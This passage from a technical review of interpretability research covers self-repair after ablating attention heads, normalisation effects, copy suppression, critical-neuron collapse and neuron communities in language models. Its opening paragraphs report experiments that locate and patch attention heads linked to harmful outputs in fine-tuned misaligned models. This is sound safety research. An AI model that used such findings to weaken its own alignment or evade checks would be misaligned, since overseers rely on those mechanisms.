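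The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly the receiving model preferred fixed harmful answers over harmless ones. On average, the transferred outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the model's own outputs had. However, the medical model had written all the fixed answers, and the experiment didn't measure how likely the models were to write such answers themselves.

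The evidence is less complete in the other direction. Patching all five heads into the original model moved its stream about 22% of the way to the medical model's on the chosen measure, 48% of the way to the finance model's and 52% to the sports model's. The paper doesn't report whether the original model then writes harmful answers, so the heads may be necessary for much of the misalignment but not sufficient for it. The patch also doesn't locate the weights that fine-tuning changed. A head in layer 21 can produce a different output because its own weights changed or because its inputs from earlier layers changed, and swapping its output carries over both effects.

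## Self-repair: later parts of the model compensate for an ablation

Later parts of a model sometimes compensate for part of the damage from an ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. The ablated component then looks less important than it was in the intact model.

### Direct effect, total effect and the difference between them

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing two quantities. The direct effect of a head is what its output adds to the logit of the correct token without passing through later components. Let $c$ be the head's output at the last position and $w$ the correct token's vector in the unembedding matrix. Let $S$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream (with the other parts of normalisation folded into the weights). Then

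$$DE_{\text{head}}=\frac{\langle c,w\rangle}{S}$$

The total effect is the whole change in that logit when the researcher ablates the head and lets everything after it recompute:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\text{logit}_{\text{ablated}}-\text{logit}_{\text{clean}}$$

If no later part of the model responded, the total effect would equal the change in the head's direct effect. Self-repair is the difference between the two:

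$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. The replacement usually adds almost nothing to the correct logit, so $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}\approx-DE_{\text{head}}$. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$, or 60% of what the head contributed.

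The formula gives a net figure. If one later component recovers 0.4 and another loses 0.3 because it depended on the ablated head, the result is 0.1. The result can also be negative for a head with a positive direct effect. This means the ablation did further damage downstream, and Rushing and Nanda don't count it as self-repair.

Freezing activations separates the direct effect from the compensation:

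1. Run the intact model and save the output of every component, along with $S$.
2. Ablate the head, but hold all later outputs and $S$ at their saved values. Nothing can respond, so the change in the logit is $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$.
3. Ablate the head again and let everything recompute. The change is now $\Delta\text{logit}$.

Subtracting the change in step 2 from the change in step 3 gives the self-repair.

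### How researchers found it

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while studying the name task in GPT-2 small. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three of the known ones, which are heads that copy the right name to the answer. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that now contributed directly to the answer and, using an arbitrary cutoff, labeled eight of them backup name movers.

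Before the ablation, four of these eight heads resembled ordinary name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two attended mainly to the name that was the wrong answer. Some of the recovery also came from the negative name movers, which lowered the right name's logit less than before or, in the case of head 10.7, raised it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. Ablating a layer should lower this logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because it also deprives later layers of their usual input. For most prompts and layers,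 the logit fell by less than the direct effect.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the top token, lowered it less after the ablation.

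To measure the whole response to ablating attention layer $m$, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all later attention and MLP layers:

$$CE_m=\sum_{l>m}\Delta DE(\text{attention}_l)+\sum_{l\ge m}\Delta DE(\text{MLP}_l)$$

The second sum includes layer $m$ itself because its MLP comes after its attention block. Compensation tracked direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance across prompts. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers supplied more of the compensation after early ablations, and MLPs supplied nearly all of it by layer 23. The earliest layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, since their outputs matter mainly as inputs to later layers.

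Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads rather than a whole layer, and used a broader range of text than factual prompts. They tested Pythia 1B on one million tokens from its training data, and repeated the test on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama 7B. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they averaged each head's results over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in later layers, ablation led to self-repair, but the repair was usually incomplete.

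Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later parts of the model recovered almost nothing, and sometimes they recovered more than the head had contributed, which improved the prediction. For head 20.14 in Pythia 410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that the model repaired a fixed share of the damage.

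Rushing and Nanda think searches for circuits can often tolerate self-repair. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when later parts repair some of the damage. The main risk is that a search wrongly leaves out components near the cutoff.

### Normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B. In this model, each layer's attention block and MLP run in parallel on the same input, so only the final normalisation comes after the last heads. Normalisation alone must therefore be able to produce self-repair.

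Let $r$ be the final residual stream, so that the correct logit is $\langle r,w\rangle/S$. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scaling factor from $S$ to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\text{logit}'=\frac{\langle r,w\rangle+\langle\Delta h,w\rangle}{S'}=\frac{S}{S'}\big(\text{logit}+\Delta DE_{\text{head}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$ uses the original scaling factor. Subtracting the original logit gives

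$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If the ablation makes the stream shorter, $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the model amplifies everything left in the stream. Take a correct logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=0.02\times10-1.02\times0.5=0.20-0.51=-0.31$$

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so normalisation has repaired 0.19. If the ratio were about 1.053, the logit wouldn't fall at all. Such a ratio is realistic, because Rushing and Nanda report that ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%. In Pythia 160M, zero-ablating one such head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had a positive direct effect.

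They suggest that the stream gets shorter because components tend to push in similar directions, especially when several of them promote the same next token. A replacement from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. Among the 2% of tokens where head 11.2 in Pythia 160M had the largest direct effects, the ratio was above 1 on 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

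Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but this is a very rough estimate. Rushing and Nanda clipped each token's share to between 0% and 100% because some raw values were extreme. They note that the average could partly reflect normalisation repairing more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

The amount of repair also depends on the metric, because normalisation amplifies the logits of wrong answers too. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 8 and the head doesn't affect it. The logit difference is 2 before the ablation and $1.02\times(9.5-8)=1.53$ afterwards. It falls by 0.47, so normalisation has repaired only 0.03 of the 0.5. The logit difference between two strong candidates therefore shows much less of this kind of repair than the correct logit alone.

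### Neurons that stop erasing

Later components often cancel part of what earlier ones have written, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. The early component's direct effect is 1. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair, although no other component now does what the ablated one did.

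Rushing and Nanda traced erasure to individual MLP neurons. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia 160M, the neuron that repaired the most in the last MLP layer was usually one that had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. When they ablated head 30.8 in Llama 7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 recovered at least 10% of the head's direct effect for more than 40% of the tokens they examined.

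The neurons that repaired the most varied from token to token. For head 10.11, Rushing and Nanda listed the top ten on each token, and no neuron was on the list for more than 16% of the tokens. They also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer change a little after an ablation, with effects that largely cancel. Looking only at the neurons with the most repair misses those that made the damage worse.

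### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also erase what earlier components predict. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" because that word is already in the text. Head 10.7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for the correct word, "war". Ablating the components that predicted "love" makes the head attend less to that word, and the suppression stops.

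Copy suppression seems to be what the head mainly does on ordinary text. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's output, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The weights also support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most.

The name task looks different in this light. The name movers copy "Mary" from the text, so head 10.7 suppresses "Mary", even though the copied word is correct here. Ablating the name movers switches the suppression off. To find out how much this contributes, McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation ($x_i$) and after it ($y_i$). The share of self-repair due to head $k$ is

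$$\frac{y_k-x_k}{\sum_i(y_i-x_i)}$$

The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the self-repair. The backup heads accounted for much of the rest. Unlike the negative heads, they had no large negative effect in the intact model, but they contributed to the right answer after the ablation.

### Dividing up the repair

Freezing can also show where the repair comes from. The researcher ablates the head, freezes everything after it, then unfreezes one kind of component at a time. The table continues the example with a correct logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.5. The last value is invented to make the total fall 0.2, as in the first example.

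| Run | Later heads and MLPs | Normalisation | Correct logit | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Normal | Normal | 10.00 | |
| Head ablated | Frozen | Frozen | 9.50 | −0.50 |
| Head ablated | Frozen | Recomputed | 9.69 | +0.19 |
| Head ablated | Recomputed | Recomputed | 9.80 | +0.11 |

The model repairs 0.30 in total, of which 0.19 comes from normalisation and 0.11 from later heads and MLPs. Unfreezing normalisation and the later components in a different order could change the split, because normalisation also rescales what those components add. Rushing and Nanda calculated their own split by measuring the changes in later heads and MLPs with the original scaling factor and attributing the remainder to normalisation.

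They also recommend freezing normalisation during an ablation, or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Freezing more than normalisation changes what the ablation measures. If every later activation is frozen, for example, a head that acts only through later heads appears to do nothing.

### Redundancy that was already active

A model can keep working after an ablation without any self-repair. Suppose head A and a later head B each add 1 to the correct logit. If a researcher removes A, B still adds 1, which may be enough for the right answer. The table compares this case, where B doesn't respond to the loss of A, with the two kinds of self-repair. In every case, A and B together add 2 in the intact model.

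| | A and B, intact | A and B, after ablating A | Fall in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active redundancy | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 2 and 0 | 0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Reduced erasure | 4 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

With active redundancy, B's contribution doesn't change, so there is no self-repair and the fall of 1 equals A's direct effect. But if the researcher measures only accuracy, all three models might still give the right answer.

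An ablation may do little damage because later parts of the model compensate or because spare heads were already active, so low damage is not evidence of self-repair. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to measure what the later components contributed before and after the ablation. Most pruning experiments don't do this, so their results could reflect either case.

### Why models do this

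Nobody ablates heads during ordinary training, so it is puzzling that models can cope with it. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as the cause, since a model trained with it benefits from having backups. But the Chinchilla-type model, which DeepMind trained without dropout, still showed the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in models trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it might have encouraged backup heads in GPT-2 small.

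McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training involves a "natural dropout", in which a weight update occasionally breaks one part of the network. A model with backups would lose less performance when this happened. They present no evidence for this conjecture.

Some self-repair may be a side effect of mechanisms that exist for other reasons. Copy suppression lowers the model's loss by correcting overconfident copying, and would do so even if nobody ever ablated a head. Normalisation, which is part of the architecture, rescales the residual stream after any change. Neither mechanism explains why a backup head should begin to copy the right name.

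Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token and many components reduce the remaining error. When an early head has already copied the right name, a later head has little error left to correct. Ablating the early head leaves that error in place for the later head to correct, so we would expect self-repair.

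On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even in the intact model. On the name task, they start copying names if they receive the residual stream that normally goes into the name movers. Some heads also respond to their own output. When Rushing and Nanda added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the head's direct effect fell, as if its job had already been done.

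But other heads responded to their own output by contributing more. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression that models don't repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads. Some behaviours, such as the name task, need a chain of different steps, so a later head can't simply redo an earlier one's work. The hypothesis might hold for heads that push directly towards an answer but not for those that prepare information for other heads.

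Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the cause of self-repair in the training data. Natural text has structure at several levels. For example, a document's topic affects its sentences, which affect the individual words. Several passages can then give evidence about the topic, and different components may learn to use different passages. Rohweder and colleagues argue that this creates overlapping sources of information, which let a model compensate when one is missing.

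Researchers tested whether self-repair depends on the structure of the training data by training small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequences. In the first kind, a hidden variable for the whole sequence influenced certain tokens in every segment. The second kind had similar surface statistics but no such variable. Ablating single heads led to clear compensation in the models trained on the first kind and almost none in the others. Ablating whole layers gave a weaker difference, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

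Rohweder and colleagues also compared larger models. The Hydra effect appeared in a model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar and in OLMo 1B, which was trained on natural text. It did not appear in a model trained on text in which each token depended only on the few tokens before it. In the two models with the effect, compensation appeared in the deeper layers early in training and was concentrated in the middle layers by the end.

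These experiments are good evidence that the structure of the data can matter. But one theorem in the theory behind them implies that ablating one of two specialised units doesn't lower the correct token's score on average, whereas McGrath and colleagues found that compensation restored only about 70% of the loss.

### Compensation in newer models

Most research on self-repair concerns models from 2023 or earlier. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) again used GPT-2 small, fine-tuning it on the name task. Self-repair for name mover head 9.9 increased roughly linearly with training, then changed abruptly. This suggests that training a model on a task can make ablation a less reliable guide to how the model performs it, but the result is preliminary and concerns a single head.

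In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They argue that some later components already oppose an earlier one in the intact model, and that self-repair occurs because an ablation releases this opposition. They also argue that self-repair is less noisy than Rushing and Nanda thought.

The models had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the core's signal gradually. Let $a$ be the activation of a core neuron on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. The researchers set it to

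$$a(\lambda)=\frac{a+a'}{2}-\frac{\lambda}{2}(a'-a)$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda=0$ it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda=-1$ it has its partner's activation.

This scale shows that simple deletion can be misleading, because it can reverse or strengthen a neuron's signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 gives $\lambda=-2$ on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and $\lambda=2$ on the false statement, which doubles the signal in favour of the right answer.

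Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later components supported the right verdict at each value of $\lambda$. They looked at single neurons and other single directions in the weights. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should contribute a constant amount up to some point and then change suddenly. They found something close to a straight line between $\lambda=-1$ and $\lambda=1$:

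$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the component's contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma$ is its response to the core. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component opposes whatever the core writes. Of the 81 testable directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ explained 65–91% of the variance in the results at two others, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the name task followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

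Compensation occurs in these newer models, and much of it appears to be gradual. The results are less decisive about whether it is always released opposition. In the earlier table, B's contribution rises in both the backup and reduced-erasure cases when A's signal disappears, so both would have a negative slope. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of statements. If a component switched on suddenly but at a different point for each statement, the average could still look like a straight line.

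Their estimate of normalisation's share is also much lower than the earlier one, at no more than 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The two figures needn't conflict, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't shorten the residual stream vector as removing a head's output often does. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, and only the token where the model gives its verdict, so we don't yet know whether compensation follows the same pattern when a model writes longer text.

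## Ablating and pruning neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads but 458,752 MLP neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. That is far too many to ablate one at a time, so researchers first rank the neurons to choose candidates. Removing the candidates sometimes leaves the model unable to write about anything, and sometimes damages one behaviour while leaving most others intact. We learn much about what particular neurons do only when the damage is selective.

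### Neurons whose loss breaks the whole model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for very small sets of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse. They searched 21 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured collapse by perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the correct next token over a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

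A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The search went as follows:

1. They ran the model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and recorded the activation $A_s$ of every neuron $s$.
2. They added random noise to the token embeddings and ran the model again, 100 times in all, to get the noisy activations $A_s^{(i)}$.
3. They ranked the neurons by how much the noise changed them on average, $\frac1{100}\sum_i|A_s-A_s^{(i)}|$.
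4. They set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Between 3 and 45 neurons were enough in every model. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400. In Gemma 7B, zeroing three neurons raised it from 9.98 to $6\times10^{21}$, which is the rise of 20 orders of magnitude that the abstract mentions in connection with the Qwen model. Random guessing would give a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma, so the damaged model gave the correct tokens far less probability, on average, than guessing would. The mildest case was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where it took 45 neurons to raise perplexity from 7.40 to 101. Three models with 70 or 72 billion parameters scored zero on all seven benchmarks after the ablation, and two of them answered simple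 questions with strings of backslashes.

The collapse is sudden. For two small models, Qin and colleagues tested every subset of the four critical neurons:

| Critical neurons zeroed | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 13.47 |
| Any one | 18.12–18.48 | 13.44–13.67 |
| Any two | 18.98–19.68 | 13.86–14.19 |
| Any three | 22.69–24.85 | 15.39–30.22 |
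| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

As long as one of the four remains, the model still works fairly well. A search that removed neurons one at a time would have missed all of them. The larger sets may include neurons that don't matter, because the procedure removes neurons in ranked order until the model breaks and never tries putting the earlier ones back.

The critical neurons seem to be stable across input texts and between related models. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, searches using 16 texts in five languages all found the same three neurons. Zeroing the seven neurons found in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct also raised the perplexity of the Llama 3 70B base model from 4.35 to 33 million.

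### Critical neurons and the super weight

These "neurons" probably differ from the hidden MLP units that this report calls neurons, because the published rates imply about 226 million of them in Llama 3 8B, nearly 500 times the number of hidden units in its MLPs. Most of the critical ones belong to the down projection, the matrix that turns the hidden units' activations into the MLP's output, and are most likely single numbers in that output. Zeroing units in the two matrices that feed the hidden layer did far less damage. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the 1,000 most noise-sensitive of these units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498.

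The down projection is also where Yu and colleagues found the "super weight" in 2024. They reported that setting one weight in an early layer of Llama 7B to zero destroyed its ability to write text and raised perplexity by three orders of magnitude. If $W$ is the down projection and $n_u$ the activation of hidden neuron $u$, the $i$-th number in the MLP's output is

$$o_i=\sum_u W_{iu}\,n_u$$

The super weight is a single weight $W_{iu}$ that multiplies a very large activation, which makes $o_i$ very large. Zeroing this weight removes one product from the sum $o_i$, and zeroing $o_i$ removes the whole sum, so both interventions can delete the same large value.

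Qin and colleagues argue that their finding is fundamentally different from that of Yu and colleagues. They say that removing a super weight only reduces accuracy, but Yu and colleagues reported a more severe effect. A better argument is that the collapse Qin and colleagues found requires removing several neurons together. They also found the same collapse with 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and conclude that critical neurons aren't just unusually large values. This result rules out rounding errors but not large values, which would be large at any precision. Stronger evidence for their view is that removing the neurons with the largest activations, even 1,000 of them, didn't produce a comparable collapse in three large models.

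Another of their experiments hints at what the critical neurons do. They multiplied the seven in Llama 3.3 70B by a factor $\beta$ instead of deleting them:

| $\beta$ | 1 (intact) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.54 | 6.09 | 2,194 | 3,850,230 | 25.8 |

Reversing the sign of these neurons' values did far less harm than deleting the values. If later layers used detailed information from them, reversing the sign should have caused severe disruption. The later layers seem to depend mostly on the values being large, whether positive or negative. That would fit a nearly constant value that keeps the later computation in its normal range. Mean ablation, which preserves such a value, would test this. Until then, the collapse is good evidence that models have a weak point, but weak evidence that these neurons control core language processing.

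### Ranking neurons by comparing two datasets

To find neurons that matter for one ability, researchers can compare activations on text that requires the ability with activations on other text. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) developed a method of this kind, selective pruning, to make a model lose one ability and keep the rest. Each neuron $n$ gets the score

$$\text{score}(n)=\frac{\text{Imp}(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{\text{Imp}(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

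where the importance of a neuron on a dataset can simply be its average absolute activation, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average of 3 on program code and 1 on ordinary prose would score about 3. Pochinkov and Schoots then deleted the neurons with the highest scores, and the ability they targeted suffered more than the others.

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) looked for neurons behind demographic bias. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as "The old neighbor knocked on the door" and "The young neighbor knocked on the door". They scored each neuron by the absolute difference between its mean activations on the two prompts, averaged over the pairs, and zeroed the neurons with the highest scores. The problem they ran into was that a high score shows only that a neuron is more active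 on one kind of text, not how it affects the output.

Removing at most 40 neurons from Llama 3.2 1B hardly affected its general ability, and the model kept an average of 99.49% of its benchmark scores. But the measured bias rose in some runs and fell in others, and the direction could change as more neurons were removed. This happened because the neuron scores use an absolute value, which gives the same score to a neuron that strengthens a stereotype and one that weakens it.

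The score also doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. The last layer had the strongest average signal in all 30 combinations of model, language and category, possibly in part because activations there are larger to begin with.

### Removing the most and least task-specific neurons

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, do correct for normal variation. They studied versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics or programming, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Their score for neuron $n$ in layer $l$ is

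$$S_n^{l}=\frac{\mu_{\text{target},n}^{l}-\mu_{\text{distractor},n}^{l}}{\sigma_n^{l}+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the neuron's mean absolute activation on each kind of prompt and $\sigma$ its standard deviation over all prompts. The target prompts were school maths problems or Python tasks. The distractors were questions about short passages and everyday conversations.

Siam and colleagues removed neurons from both ends of this ranking. Their selective pruning deletes the neurons with the lowest scores, which are relatively more active on the distractors, and their reverse pruning deletes those with the highest scores. Both methods remove the same share of neurons from every layer and leave the attention heads unchanged. Pochinkov and Schoots used "selective pruning" to mean deleting neurons tied to the target.

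Under reverse pruning, performance on the target task came close to failure at about 5% and collapsed entirely at about 10%. Selective pruning caused a slower decline:

| Neurons removed by selective pruning | Maths 7B | Maths 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84.0% | 85.4% | 62.8% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 82.1% | 79.3% | 45.1% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 32.9% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 22.4% | 43.3% | 6.7% |
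| 35%, then fine-tuned | 73.8% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 31.1% |

The maths models are scored by the share of answers they got right, and the code models by the share of HumanEval's 164 programming problems they solved at the first attempt. The small code model lost nearly nine tenths of its score, so the decline is gradual only compared with reverse pruning. Accuracy also doesn't reflect all of the damage. At 35%, the large maths model failed to stop properly in 99.55% of its outputs, often after giving the right answer.

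For the last row, the researchers retrained the pruned models with LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains small additional matrices. This recovered part of the loss, but the result is for a retrained model, as it was when Voita and colleagues pruned heads.

Some evidence also suggests that the damage is selective. Reverse pruning left the models' answers to the distractor prompts fairly similar to the intact models' answers, and selective pruning changed them more. However, similarity is a lenient measure because a wrong answer can closely resemble a right one. The researchers report that random pruning did more harm than selective pruning on the target task. We would need a direct comparison with random removal of an equal share (10%) to interpret the collapse under reverse pruning.

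Even then, the collapse would not locate mathematics in a few neurons, because ten percent of the hidden neurons in the 7B model is about 54,000. Selectivity measures how much more strongly a neuron responds to the target than to the distractors, not how useful it is. Siam and colleagues give the example of two neurons, one with average activations of 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on the distractors, the other with 0.1 and 0.4. The difference is −0.3 for both, so they can get the same score, although the first is five times as active on the target. Selective pruning may remove many neurons that help with both tasks, which could explain why performance falls faster beyond 15–20%.

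### Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task

Both of these methods require the researcher to pick an ability first. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts, then investigated what those neurons do. The work comes mainly from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and uses Llama 3.1 8B.

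They began by estimating how much each neuron affects the prediction on ten million prompts, drawn mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. If $h_{lj}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and $\hat y$ is the model's top prediction, the score is

$$a_{lj}(x)=\left|\,h_{lj}(x)\,\frac{\partial \ln p(\hat y\mid x)}{\partial h_{lj}(x)}\right|$$

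This is the linear estimate of the effect of zeroing that Michel and colleagues used for attention heads, but without averaging over texts. As a check, Shilov and colleagues compared its results with sets of neurons that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

For each prompt, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers. They then built a graph linking pairs of neurons that appear on the same prompts more often than chance predicts. Suppose two neurons each appear on 1% of the ten million prompts. If the neurons were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. If they appear together on 1,300, the count is about 9.5 standard deviations above chance. This number, the z-score,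 is the strength of the link, and the graph omits links below 8.

An algorithm called Leiden then divides the graph into groups. It looks for the division that maximises

$$\sum_C\left(e_C-\gamma\,\frac{n_C(n_C-1)}{2}\right)$$

where $e_C$ is the total strength of the links inside group $C$ and $n_C$ is its number of neurons. The fraction counts the pairs in the group, so a group scores above zero only if its average link is stronger than $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ produces smaller, tighter groups. Shilov and colleagues used six values between 32 and 1,024 and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons, which they call communities. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that were among the top five of their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts.

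### Three causal tests

Neurons can be active together without doing anything together, so Shilov and colleagues tested the groups by ablation on another ten million prompts. Let $S$ be some of the layers in which community $C$ has neurons, and let $C_S$ be its neurons in those layers. All three tests set activations to zero at the last token only and compare the new prediction with the original one, $p_x$:

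$$\begin{aligned}
\text{community necessity:}\quad & D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_x\,\|\,p_x^{-C_S}\big)\ge 0.7\\
\text{sufficiency:}\quad & D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_x\,\|\,p_x^{\,C|S}\big)\le 0.2\\
\text{layer necessity:}\quad & D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_x\,\|\,p_x^{-S}\big)\ge 0.7
\end{aligned}$$

The prediction $p_x^{-C_S}$ comes from a run without the community's neurons. For $p_x^{\,C|S}$, the researchers keep the community and the always-on neurons and zero every other MLP neuron in the layers $S$. For $p_x^{-S}$, they keep only the always-on neurons.

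The layer test is needed because sufficiency can be trivial. If the MLPs in $S$ didn't affect a prediction, it would survive even if a researcher deleted all but any handful of their neurons. If effects simply added up, a community that passed the other two tests would also pass this one, because deleting the whole layer would remove the community's large contribution and a small one from the rest. But later layers and the softmax are non-linear, so the researchers have to run the layer test too.

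The community they describe in most detail makes the model continue with a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons in six layers between layers 2 and 14. Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial", which fits the meaning but not the article. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", the results were:

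| MLP neurons zeroed in the six layers | Number | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| The six in the community | 6 | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 86,012 | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four always-on | 86,006 | 0.053 |

Ten of the 86,016 neurons therefore account for nearly all of these layers' contribution to such predictions. Removing six neurons also did more damage than removing almost all the neurons in these layers. Without those six, the other neurons seem to push the prediction further from the original than having no neurons would.

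The group is sufficient only within the six layers. The attention heads, the MLPs in the other 26 layers and everything at earlier tokens remained intact, and these parts probably determine which words fit the sentence. Zeroing six random neurons changed almost nothing, but most neurons have little effect on any one prompt, so six other neurons with equally high attribution scores would be a stronger control.

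### Redundancy inside a community

Shilov and colleagues then kept each possible subset of the six neurons in turn, leaving the four always-on neurons active and zeroing the other neurons in the six layers. They used 100 prompts on which the whole group had passed the tests.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only the strongest (layer 14) | 0.68 |
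| The layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| The four others | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 recovers most of the behaviour by itself, but removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another. The redundancy may be smaller than KL divergence suggests, because KL divergence barely changes once words that start with a vowel have nearly all the probability. Measuring the logits as well would show how much each neuron adds.

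Other communities are less redundant. One group of seven neurons helps copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the "Delta" in the file name "Delta.exe". Removing one of its neurons raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### What the 10.3% coverage figure means

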